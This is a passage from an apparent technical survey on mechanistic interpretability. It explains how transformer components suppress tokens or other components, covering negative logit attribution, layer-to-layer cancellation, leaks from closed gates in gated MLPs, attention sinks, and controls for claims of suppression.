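Evidence from the weights is easier to get for neurons than for heads, because a neuron always writes along the same output vector. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix. This gives one number per vocabulary token, which measures how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit when it fires. They then examined the shape of the distribution of these numbers.

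We can identify suppression neurons by the kurtosis and skew of their effects on tokens. Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution lies far out in its tails, and it is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and leaves most alone. Skew shows which tail is longer. Among neurons with high kurtosis, those with positive skew promote a small set of tokens, and those with negative skew suppress a small set. Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron that suppresses tokens containing an opening parenthesis and another that suppresses the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.

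These statistics were nearly the same in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting points. Promoting neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons near the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern, so it does not depend on GPT-2's shared embedding matrix.

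The sign is easy to read in GPT-2 and Pythia, whose neurons use plain GELU. For the gated neurons of the Llama and Gemma families, negative skew shows only that the neuron could suppress those tokens. To tell whether it does, one must also check the sign of its activation on real text.

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For instance, the neuron that suppresses years tends to fire just before a year. They guess that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several promoting and suppressing neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them would. If they are right, an active suppression neuron indicates that the tokens it suppresses are plausible next tokens.

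### Neurons that oppose the correct verb

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such opposition weakens the correct answer when Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The study reduced the mechanism to 18 neurons and one attention head, which carries the subject's number to the end of the phrase. Eight of the neurons come after the head and affect the choice of verb. Three of these promote the correct form and five write against it.

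Four of the five opposing neurons are active after plural subjects and almost inactive after singular ones, and the fifth does the reverse. Yao and colleagues measured their effect on the gap between the log probabilities of the correct and the wrong verb form. In the intact model the gap averaged 3.48 over 192 test sentences, which makes the correct form about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Replacing any one neuron's activation with its average widened the gap by 2.7% to 7.0%. Doing this for all five widened it by 24.7%, to about 4.34.

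Given that range, the five separate effects sum to between 17.8% and 30.7%, so the joint effect is what we would expect if they simply add up. Fixed writes gave this result in the worked model, whereas gates that compensate for one another would have had a joint effect larger than the sum. Each neuron has only a small effect alone, so a search with a high cut-off would miss them all. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept strong opposing neurons when they pruned the circuit.

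### How a suppressing head develops in training

Pythia's developers released 154 training snapshots of each model, so researchers can track how a suppressor forms. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) does this for the indirect object task in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three go through a phase in which they tend to rank the wrong, repeated name above the right one. At worst, the 160M model ranked the right name higher on only 32% of prompts, while its general language modelling was steadily improving.

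Dahiya and Blondin chose the suppressing head in each model by ablation. In the fully trained model, they replaced each head's output with an average, one head at a time, and picked the head whose replacement most reduced the preference for the right name. After choosing the head, they examined its attention and its direct effect on the repeated name, both in the fully trained model and at the early low point. In the table, attention is the share of the final position's attention that goes to the second mention of that name.

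| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | 8.9 | 12.12 | 11.0 |
| Attention, at the low point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Attention, fully trained | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Direct projection, at the low point | −0.034 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| Direct projection, fully trained | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Fall in logit difference when replaced | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
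| Share of the early deficit closed by transplant | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

For the last row, Dahiya and Blondin put the trained head's weights into the same head of the early model and left everything else unchanged. In the 160M model, this raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, and the correct name had the higher logit on 69% of prompts. The early model already supplied inputs that the trained head could use, so at least part of what the model lacked was in the head's own weights. Other heads were already copying the repeated name, and replacing the prompt-specific part of their output with an average improved the early models at all three sizes.

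The table also shows why a large negative attribution can't replace ablation. The 1B head has the strongest direct projection but the smallest effect when replaced. Other components may compensate more in the larger model, and raw projections are hard to compare across models of different sizes. The ablation result is also ambiguous because it measures the head's total effect. These heads attend to the same word as the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small, which act by changing where the name movers attend, so some of the fall of 2.66 could come from changes in what later heads attend to. Path patching from the head straight to the logits would separate the head's direct effect from this indirect one.

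Which head becomes the main suppressor seems to depend partly on chance, since it differed between two GPT-2 models trained independently at Stanford. Replacing these heads had almost no effect early in training, but at the end it reduced the logit difference by 1.9 in one model and 1.5 in the other.

### Suppressing one answer or promoting another

A token can become less likely because a component writes against it, because the components that promote it write less, or because something else promotes a competing token. Three studies from 2026 describe suppression in middle or late layers, and in each it matters which of these happened.

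Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. The more likely the word was without the instruction, the more often the model used it anyway: in 5% of samples for the least likely words and 44% for the most likely. Rana then computed the direct attribution of every layer to the forbidden word. For the most likely words, the last layer's contributions were:

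| Last layer's contribution to the forbidden word | Model obeyed | Model disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | −1.18 | −0.78 |
| MLP | +9.66 | +12.43 |

Attention writes against the forbidden word, and does so more strongly when the model obeys, but the difference is only 0.40. The difference for the MLP layer is 2.77, although it never writes against the word and only promotes it less. Without the instruction, the two groups had nearly identical contributions. Close to nine tenths of the difference in this layer therefore comes from weaker promotion. Something upstream has changed the MLP layer's input, which is closer to partly keeping the layer from activating than to writing against the word. Direct attribution does not show what caused that change.

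Patching gave a similar result. Rana replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a run without the instruction. Doing this in the last layer raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed. Replacing the attention output of any single layer changed that probability by at most 0.10. All these figures come from the corrected second version of the paper. The first version had measurement errors, including applying the final normalisation twice at the last layer.

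The evidence for letter counting is weaker. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the answer was 1, 2 or 3. Most of the models did little better than guessing, but simple classifiers trained on their internal activations recovered the right count with over 80% accuracy in most layers. Datta and colleagues concluded that the last layers suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

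One measure of suppression is the gap between the probability of the model's answer and the probability of the correct answer, read from the residual stream before and after each layer's attention and MLP. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last layer's MLP, 9 at the last layer's attention and 8 at the last layer's MLP. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last layer's MLP.

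As Datta and colleagues acknowledge, this gap also grows when a component promotes the wrong answer and leaves the correct one alone. Suppose "1" (wrong) and "2" (correct) each have a probability of 50%, and a component adds 1 to the logit of "1" only. The probabilities become 73% and 27%, and the gap goes from 0 to 46 points, although the component hasn't written against "2". The averages also come from roughly 100 prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap had to open somewhere before the output. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to nearly everything, so a late layer that always promotes "1" would explain the result about as well. Patching found a late attention head in that model that works against the correct answer. This is better evidence of suppression, but the patching score also compares the correct count with its rivals. Measuring the direct attribution of each late component to the correct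 count alone would settle most of this.

To complete a negated prompt such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes mammals directly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found signs of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The direct construction was more prominent, although one would expect negation to rely mainly on suppression.

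They first blocked attention layers from moving information to the final position to find which layers matter, and the effect was strongest around layer 14 of Llama. They then projected the attention outputs of the middle layers onto the vocabulary and had another language model judge the ten most promoted and the ten most suppressed tokens. In over 80% of examples, at least one promoted token fitted the negation, such as "solid" for "not a gas". At least one suppressed token belonged to the idea being negated in over 30% of examples, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe".

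One matching token in any of several layers is a generous standard, so the two percentages are more useful for comparison than as rates. The comparison may also be somewhat biased, because suppression that does not line up with recognisable words would go uncounted. When Zhou and colleagues examined learned features in later MLP layers, the most promoted tokens made sense but the most suppressed ones were mostly unreadable.

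Zhou and colleagues also traced many of the models' mistakes to attention heads that promote the wrong answer, so a model can miss the right answer without any component writing against it. Models often complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", because attention heads in later layers promote words that commonly go with "fly". Limiting attention from a certain layer onwards to the first and the current token raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%.

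### Earlier layers and directions that do not match words

Direct attribution is most reliable for components near the output, because little computation remains between what they write and the logits. Later layers read and transform what earlier components write, and sometimes erase it. The layer 0 head that Janiak and colleagues studied is an extreme case, because later heads remove about 90% of the vector that its direct attribution counts.

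The unembedding vectors also describe the early stream poorly. Rana used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there. Up to layer 21 of 28, the forbidden word had a probability close to zero whether or not the model later produced it. A component suppressing the word in these layers would therefore have been hard to detect using the unembedding vectors.

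To find suppression between two internal components, one can replace the unembedding vector with the direction in which the target writes, $d_t$. The inner product $w_s \cdot d_t$ works at any depth and does not involve the vocabulary, but the researcher must already know the target. This ranking misses components that suppress another component by changing its input, as the S-inhibition heads do.

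## Ruling out negative writes that reject nothing

Thousands of components lower the logit of any given token, including tokens that were never likely, so a search for negative writes always finds some. Most of these reductions have nothing to do with the particular token. Before calling a component a suppressor, we need to know how much negative writing to expect by default.

### The negative mass on every token

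Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the direct attributions to the predicted token in 18 models, counting each MLP neuron and each output channel of an attention head as a component. The negative contributions totaled a median of seven times the net result. So for every unit of net increase in the logit, components add about eight units and subtract about seven.

To find out whether any of this targets a particular token, Oskin collected pairs of places in ordinary text that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, X at one place and Y at the other. Where Y wins, X is a serious rival. If models suppress rivals, X should receive an unusual amount of negative writing there. Oskin compared it with three floors, which are the values to expect if nothing singles X out:

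- the negative writing against another of the model's 50 most likely tokens;
- the negative writing against a random token from the vocabulary;
- the contributions to X with their signs shuffled, which shows how concentrated the negative side looks by chance.

| | Oskin's own model | GPT-2 | Gemma-3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative ÷ positive mass, losing token X | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
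| Same, another likely token | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Same, random token | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of components that supply 90% of the negative mass on X | 26% | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| Same, signs shuffled | 26% | 23% | 16% | 20% |

The losing token, X, received about as much negative writing as a token that was never a candidate, and this writing was as spread out as expected by chance. The net push on X was still positive in at least 95% of pairs. X lost because other components promoted the winning token, Y, more strongly, by a median of three to five logits.

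The usual ablation check does not rule this out. When Oskin removed the eight components in GPT-2 that lowered the logit of X most, that logit rose by 1.6. The same procedure raised the logit of the other likely token by 1.8. Removing the most negative of tens of thousands of contributions will produce a similar rise for almost any token, so the rise for X is not good evidence of suppression.

Part of the negative mass doesn't depend on the input. Oskin split each component's activation into its average over positions and the deviation from that average. The average accounted for about half of the negative mass in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma and Qwen. Excluding it didn't change the conclusions.

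These results don't show that specific suppressors are absent. GPT-2 small contains head 10.7, whose copy suppression does depend on content. Medians over a hundred pairs would hide a head that matters for only some of them, and 10.7 probably suppresses some of the comparison tokens too, since it acts on any predicted word that has already occurred in the text. Oskin's accounting also covers only direct writes, but it does rule out treating the large negative total as a sign that the model has considered and rejected a token.

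### Adjacent layers that write against each other

The same problem arises between layers, where there is no vocabulary to compare against. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between what one layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds. A cosine of −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2 in five of seven model families, and in places it reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

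This is far from what chance would produce, since the cosine of two independent random vectors in a stream of 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.016. But ruling out independence shows little, because the next layer reads what the previous one wrote. Patrawala and colleagues therefore scaled the earlier layer's write from zero to double its size at the input of the next layer. The opposition grew almost in proportion, so the later layer's write is a reaction to the earlier one.

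They also measured the later layer's response to small pushes in different directions. Among the 50 directions that carried most of the earlier write, it cancelled some almost completely and amplified others by about half. They concluded that the correction is selective and suggested the propose-and-reject hypothesis, in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. Patrawala and colleagues say they did not test this hypothesis.

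A negative projection between neighbouring layers may show which content the model rejects, or it may only mean that the later layer shrinks everything in its input.

### Putting something else in place of the write

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested the hypothesis by replacing the earlier layer's write with a vector that carries none of its content and running the next layer again. Let $v$ be the original write. The next layer's projection on $v$, in units of the length of $v$, splits into two parts:

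$$C - D(v)$$

$C$ is how much the layer writes along $v$ when $v$ is missing from its input. The damping, $D(v)$, is how much less it writes along $v$ because $v$ is present. The layers cancel when $D(v)$ is larger than $C$.

In Llama-3.2-1B, $C$ is 0.257 and $D(v)$ is 0.502, so the projection is −0.245. The layer damps the real write 1.17 times as strongly as a random direction $u$ of the same length, which makes $D(u)$ about 0.429. Replacing $D(v)$ with that value gives a projection of −0.172, so 70% of the cancellation would remain if the layer damped the write only as strongly as a random direction.

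A second replacement was a random draw from the earlier layer's writes, with the same covariance as the real ones. Such a draw lies in the part of the stream where that layer usually writes (its write subspace), but it carries no particular token's content. It kept 96% of the cancellation in Llama-3.2-1B. The difference between 96% and 70% is extra damping of the subspace, and only the last 4% is specific to the token's own write. The six models that cancel most divide like this:

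| Model | Any direction | Earlier layer's write subspace | Token's own write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69% | 33% | −2% |
| OLMo-1B | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Gemma-2B | 55% | 33% | 12% |

The share for the write subspace could be interpreted as the layer routinely rejecting what the previous layer tends to write, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan accept that description in one sense. But if the layer rejected writes based on their content, it would damp a write more when it fit the context badly. How surprising the next token was changed the damping by at most 4% of the cancellation in five of the six models and by 10% in OLMo-1B.

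They also split the write into individual neurons' contributions and labelled each one harmful or helpful, depending on whether it raised or lowered the model's loss. The next MLP layer damped the two kinds at rates within about 2% of each other in seven models. To check that the test could detect rejection, they added an artificial rejector that removed a quarter of each of the 64 most harmful contributions, and the test detected it in every model. Measured against this rejector, any rejection by the real layers was no more than 0.6% of a harmful contribution in six models and 6.4% in OLMo-1B.

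Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated Patrawala and colleagues' measurement on the same model, but with the write taken from a different token. They found a similar selective pattern even though the write had the wrong content. Some directions were cancelled and others amplified, though fewer were amplified than in the original measurement.

The result is less clean for three models that cancel only weakly (Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B). They met the criterion Dam and Gopalakrishnan had set in advance for refuting their claim that most of the cancellation is not specific to the write, because damping at the random direction's rate kept only 40% to 50% of their cancellation. This is mostly because the cancellation is so small that a slight excess in damping makes up much of it. In Mistral-7B, $C$ is 0.162 and $D(v)$ is 0.201, a difference of 0.039, so an excess damping of 0.02 makes up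 half the cancellation. These models also damped random draws from the earlier layer's writes more than the real write, which is hard to reconcile with rejection of the real write's content.

The split also depends somewhat on how it is measured. Dam and Gopalakrishnan left out each layer's average write and five dimensions of the stream that are large at every token. Without these steps, the share for any direction changed little in five of the six strong cancellers, but the share for the write subspace was stable in only four. Rejecting specific content therefore seems to account for at most a small part of the cancellation between neighbouring layers, though single components may still do it.

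### How a closed gate writes against its input

Most of the damping in gated models comes from neurons that one would normally call switched off. They still write a little, because SiLU dips below zero for negative gate values. Suppose a gated neuron reads a direction $r$ with its linear input vector and also writes along $r$. The stream contains $2r$, so $x_{\text{in}} = 2$, and the gate value is −1. The neuron then writes

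$$\text{SiLU}(-1) \cdot 2\,r = -0.269 \cdot 2\,r \approx -0.54\,r$$

and the stream's coefficient on $r$ falls from 2 to 1.46. If the stream contains $-2r$ instead, the neuron writes $+0.54r$, which again brings the coefficient closer to zero. With GELU the write would be $-0.32r$, and with ReLU it would be exactly zero.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan call a neuron strengthening if its output vector points along its linear input vector and weakening if it points the other way, terms they take from later work by Gerstner and colleagues. The sign of the gate reverses what each kind does. With $2r$ in the stream, the coefficients that the neuron writes along $r$ are:

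| | Gate value −1 | Gate value +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening neuron | −0.54 | +1.46 |
| Weakening neuron | +0.54 | −1.46 |

A single closed neuron has little effect, but 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a typical token. In the layers that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, 53% to 91% of neurons are strengthening. Together, the closed strengthening neurons read many directions and write back a small negative copy of each. In ten gated models, they accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping of the previous layer's write. The figure can exceed 100% because open strengthening neurons have the opposite effect.

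A closed gate can therefore produce a direct negative write itself. Suppose $r$ is the unembedding direction of a token, and an upstream suppressor lowers the gate value of a strengthening neuron from +1 to −1. The neuron's contribution to the token's logit falls from +1.46 to −0.54 (ignoring normalisation). In the intact model, the neuron now has a negative attribution, and ablating it raises the logit by 0.54. It passes both tests for a suppressor even though it is the neuron being suppressed. Removing the real suppressor raises the logit by 2. The negative write nearly vanishes at very negative gate values, and at −6 it would be only −0.03.

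The leak cannot explain every negative write, because attention heads have no such gate. Neither do the MLP neurons of GPT-2 and Pythia, the source of most evidence on suppression neurons. These models also damp their input, but mainly through active neurons whose output vector opposes their input vector, so the broader point about damping applies to them too. That point also fits *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which attributes self-repair to standing counterweights.

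### Removing the closed side

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested the mechanism by setting the activation to zero wherever the gate was closed, first in one MLP layer at a time with its input fixed. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the damping fell from 0.336 to about zero, and the cosine between the two layers' writes went from −0.184 to −0.029. In Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine went from −0.222 to +0.032. When they randomly dropped open activations instead, the cancellation became stronger. They point out that this experiment is close to a restatement of which neurons carry the damping.

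Training is a stronger test because the model could rebuild the damping in some other way during training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on another 249 million tokens and gradually scaled the closed side down to zero, but the damping did not return.

| Qwen2.5-0.5B after further training | Cosine between neighbouring layers |
|---|---|
| Closed side removed | +0.021 |
| Activation unchanged | −0.170 |
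| Open activations randomly dropped, similar loss | −0.175 |
| Open activations capped, similar loss | −0.218 |

The last two rows test whether general damage to the model could explain the lost cancellation, since removing the closed side also raised the loss by 0.165. Dam and Gopalakrishnan damaged two other versions about as much while keeping the closed side, and both still cancelled. A single run with Llama-3.2-1B also lost its cancellation, but its control did not match the loss closely enough to rule out general damage.

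The evidence from training models from scratch is weaker. With one small recipe, all three ordinary gated models cancelled, but so did one of the four models trained without the closed side. With two other recipes, even the ordinary gated models did not cancel. In a public pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models, the one with ReLU gates, which has no closed side, was closer to cancelling than the one with SiLU gates. Closed gates clearly produce the damping in the released gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, but models can also develop it in other ways.

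The damping is also of some use to the model. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan added back what an MLP layer had erased, the loss rose 1.3 to 3.5 times as much as when they added a vector of equal size along another document's write. The layer may have erased something wrong, or later layers may have adapted to a residual stream without it. They also found one small effect of content. In three models, MLP layers damped the unembedding directions of tokens that did not fit the context 1.04 to 1.14 times as strongly as those of tokens that did.

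### Reading the sign from the weights

Comparing a neuron's input and output vectors requires only the weights, but it doesn't reliably identify suppressing neurons. For gated neurons, only the relation between the two vectors matters, because reversing both the linear input vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze note. Even this relation is misleading when the gate is closed. Judging by their weights, most neurons in the early layers seem to amplify their input, but many do the opposite because most of the gates are closed.

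Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measured how far apart the two readings can be. They call a neuron's input side its reader and its output vector its writer. The simple measure is the inner product of the two weight vectors. The alternative is an effective reader, the average direction in the stream that increases the neuron's activation on real text, which takes the state of the gate into account:

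$$m_h = \langle \bar{u}_h, v_h \rangle$$

Here $\bar{u}_h$ is the effective reader of neuron $h$ and $v_h$ is its writer. When $m_h$ is negative, the neuron writes against what activates it.

In the small and medium GELU models without gates that Oh and colleagues trained, the weight-based and effective measures had the same sign for 96% to 99% of neurons. In OLMo-1B, which has gates, the measures often disagreed in the early layers. In the first layer, 0.5% of neurons opposed their readers according to the weights, compared with 99.5% according to the effective measure. In the first quarter of the network, agreement fell from 80% early in training to 17% at the end, while the share of neurons whose gates were closed on average rose from 18% to 84%. When Oh and colleagues excluded positions where the gate was negative, agreement rose to 90–92% in every gated model they checked.

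Writing against the reader is also too common to count as evidence of suppression. In Oh and colleagues' model with 405 million parameters, 83% of neurons wrote against their own reader, up from half before training. Training produces this arrangement. When they shuffled which writer belonged to which reader and resumed training, the writers partly changed to match their new readers. But only about one neuron in twelve changed the next-token logits by more than the study's cut-off. Most of the others acted on what later layers read, so a neuron that opposes its input usually isn't suppressing a token.

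### Controls for a claim of direct suppression

A negative attribution and a positive ablation result are a reasonable start, but neither rules out the default negative writing described above. The following controls do, and the first two take little compute.

1. **Compare tokens.** Measure the component's attribution to another likely token and to a random one. It should lower its supposed target clearly more than either. Copy suppression passes, because head 10.7 lowers the particular word it attends to. For a set of components chosen as the most negative, choose a set for the other token in the same way.
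2. **Subtract the average write.** What remains depends on the prompt. A fixed write disappears in this test, as in version W of the worked model, so a claim about a fixed write has to rest on the comparison between tokens.
3. **Replace the target's write.** If the claim is that a component reacts to a certain target, put in a random vector of the same length, then a random draw from the target's usual writes, and run the component again. It should react clearly more to the real write than to either replacement.
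4. **Check the gate.** For a gated neuron, record the gate value on the prompts in question and set the activation to zero where the gate is closed. If the negative write disappears, it was a leak, and the next thing to find out is what closed the gate.
5. **Plant a suppressor.** Add an artificial one of known strength and see whether the test finds it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan did this for a comparison between a token's own write and one from another document. They planted a rejector that removed a quarter of whatever did not fit the context, and it changed the result by their minimum of 0.10 in only one of six models. That comparison could easily have missed a real rejector, so they put little weight on it.

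## Finding components that keep others from activating

A switched-off component has almost no direct attribution, so ranking components by what they write will not find it. The search has to start from what the component reads. A suppressor can push an MLP neuron's input below its threshold, make an attention head attend to a token from which it copies almost nothing, or change a head's query so that the head attends less to one specific token.

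### Closing a neuron's gate

Let $g$ be the input vector that controls a neuron's gate. Because the residual stream is a sum, the pre-activation is a sum as well:

$$z = b + \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(g \cdot x_0 + \sum_c g \cdot w_c\Big)$$

Here $b$ is a bias, $\sigma$ is the scaling factor of the normalisation, and $w_c$ is the output of upstream component $c$. Each component contributes $g \cdot w_c / \sigma$. A component closes the gate if its contribution is negative and $z$ would be positive without that contribution. For example, if everything else sums to 0.8 and the suppressor contributes −1.5, then $z$ is −0.7. The test is to recompute the neuron without the suppressor's term in its input, keeping everything else unchanged.

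A gated neuron also writes nothing when its linear value is exactly zero, but it writes again if that value moves slightly in either direction, with a sign that depends on the direction. The gate turns the neuron off more reliably because it stays nearly closed across a range of strongly negative values.

Most gates are closed by default, before any particular suppressor acts. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, traced this to the stream's average over ordinary text. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, the median neuron has a positive activation at 7.6% of positions, compared with 48% in an untrained copy. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of the normalised stream that a layer reads, a neuron's average pre-activation is exactly

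$$\bar{z} = g \cdot \bar{x} + b$$

In layer 10, the median of $g \cdot \bar{x}$ is −1.23 and the median bias is −0.02. So the threshold comes almost entirely from the neuron's response to a direction that is always present. A typical gate stays closed until the rest of the stream contributes more than about 1.25.

To test this, Tuomi rescaled the stream's projection on its mean direction $\hat{m}$ at the input of one layer:

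$$x' = x + (\alpha - 1)(x \cdot \hat{m})\,\hat{m}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the projection, and setting it to 2 doubles it. The table shows how the share of activations above 0.5 changed, in percentage points.

| Change to the mean direction | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | +10.3 | +8.6 | +7.5 |
| Halved | +2.3 | +2.3 | +2.1 |
| Doubled | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
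| Equal change along a random direction | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

In layer 10, only about 1% of activations were above 0.5 before removal, and removal increased that share about ninefold. Doubling closed most of the few gates that were open. These changes had almost no effect on the untrained copy.

Removal could also open gates just by shortening the stream, since the normalisation then enlarges everything that is left. To rule this out, Tuomi moved the projection onto a different direction, which kept the length about the same. The share still rose by 7.8 points with a random direction, but by only 0.3 points with the mean direction of layer 18, which has a cosine of 0.94 with that of layer 10. The gates therefore respond to the removed direction in particular.

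The finding holds in several model families, though the evidence is thinner outside Phi-2. Removing the mean direction in one layer of Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B raised the share of positive activations by 32 and 30 percentage points, respectively. In two OPT models, however, a bias in the normalisation almost exactly cancels the mean direction, and the neurons have almost no default inhibition. Tuomi ran the replacement test only in one layer of Phi-2. The paper also reports a correlation of about 0.95 between a neuron's average pre-activation and how often it is active, but warns against relying on it because shuffling the averages among the neurons still gave 0.87 to 0.93.

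Every layer adds a little to the mean direction, so no single suppressor produces it. After Tuomi removed it at layer 6, it re-formed over the next 12 to 16 layers. Gates also became closed by default in a small model trained with attention disabled, so this inhibition doesn't depend on context.

This background complicates ablation because zero-ablating any component also removes its share of the mean direction, which could open gates even if the component suppresses nothing in particular. Mean ablation leaves the background in place but, as in the worked model, fails to detect a fixed suppressor. A reasonable control is to remove only the part of the component's output that does not lie along the mean direction. If the gate still opens, removing the shared background is not the explanation.

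### Sending an attention head to the first token

An attention head has no threshold of this kind. It gives position $j$ a score $s_{ij}$, the scaled inner product of the current query and that position's key, and the softmax converts the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one, which is why a head goes quiet by attending to positions from which it copies very little. Let $a$ be the weight on the first token, $v_j = W_{OV}x_j$ the vector the head copies from position $j$, and $p_j$ the share of the remaining attention that goes to position $j$. The head's output is

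$$h_i = a\,v_1 + (1-a)\sum_{j>1} p_j v_j$$

If the first token's value vector $v_1$ is close to zero, raising the attention weight $a$ on that token shrinks the other tokens' contribution to the head's output without changing their relative weights. Adding $\Delta$ to the first token's attention score multiplies the odds $a/(1-a)$ by $e^{\Delta}$. For example, adding 3 raises $a$ from 0.5 to 0.95, which shrinks the other tokens' contribution about tenfold.

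The first token suits this role because it can attend only to itself. If every prompt begins with the same marker, $v_1$ is the same each time and carries no information about the text. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the median head of GPT-2 Medium, the average value vector for other tokens was 19.4 times as long as $v_1$. The head still writes a little when it is "off". At $a = 0.95$, the first token contributes about 5% of the length of a typical value vector, roughly as much as all the other tokens together.

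Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that switch heads off in this way. If $\hat{w}_n$ is a neuron's output vector scaled to length one and $k_1$ is the head's key for the first token, the score is

$$D_n = \hat{w}_n^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top}\, k_1$$

An active neuron adds a multiple of its output vector to the stream. The matrix $W_Q$ turns this into a change in the query, and the inner product with $k_1$ gives the resulting change in the first token's score. A positive $D_n$ suggests that the neuron deactivates the head, and a negative $D_n$ suggests that the neuron activates it. $D_n$ doesn't account for the other keys. A neuron that raised every position's score equally would have a high $D_n$ but no effect on the attention weights, so a high $D_n$ only identifies a candidate.

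They tested candidate neurons by path ablation, deleting a neuron's contribution to one head's input at one position and leaving everything else unchanged. They measured the change in the head's attention to the first token and in the norm of its output. They used only positions in the second half of each text, since short contexts can produce spurious effects. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 had the highest score in its layer for head 0 in layer 5. Removing its positive activations reduced the head's attention to the first token and increased the norm of the head's output. This is good evidence that the neuron gates the head, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on this gating.

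### Active and dormant heads

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes heads that switch between active and dormant states depending on the text. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but not on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero clearly increased the model's loss on code but hardly changed it on Wikipedia, so a test on Wikipedia alone would miss the head's effect on code.

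Guo and colleagues call a head dormant whenever it contributes little. The definition used here is narrower and requires that the component would write if another were removed. Their toy experiment shows why the difference matters. They trained a one-layer transformer on character sequences in which the next character usually depended only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters the model had to copy the character before the trigger. The single attention head did the copying and attended to the first token everywhere else. There was no earlier component to cause this, so the head's own weights were enough to make it dormant.

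Guo and colleagues attribute such heads to a feedback loop in training. When anything a head copied would make the prediction worse, training moves its attention to a token with a small value vector. The extra attention then pushes that vector closer to zero. Replacing the softmax with ReLU in the toy model prevented both effects.

Attending to the first token is also too common to indicate that a head is a suppressor. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 70% of heads do it to some degree.

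Later work has tested whether these heads matter by removing them. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Removing a head that attended strongly to the first token had almost no effect in any of the models. Removing many such heads together gave mixed results:

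| | Share pruned | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 59.7% → 59.4% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 65.3% → 52.4% | 7.7 → 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Sok and colleagues chose the heads by their attention on MMLU questions, and some of those heads may be active on other text. Some may also back each other up, which removing one head at a time would not reveal.

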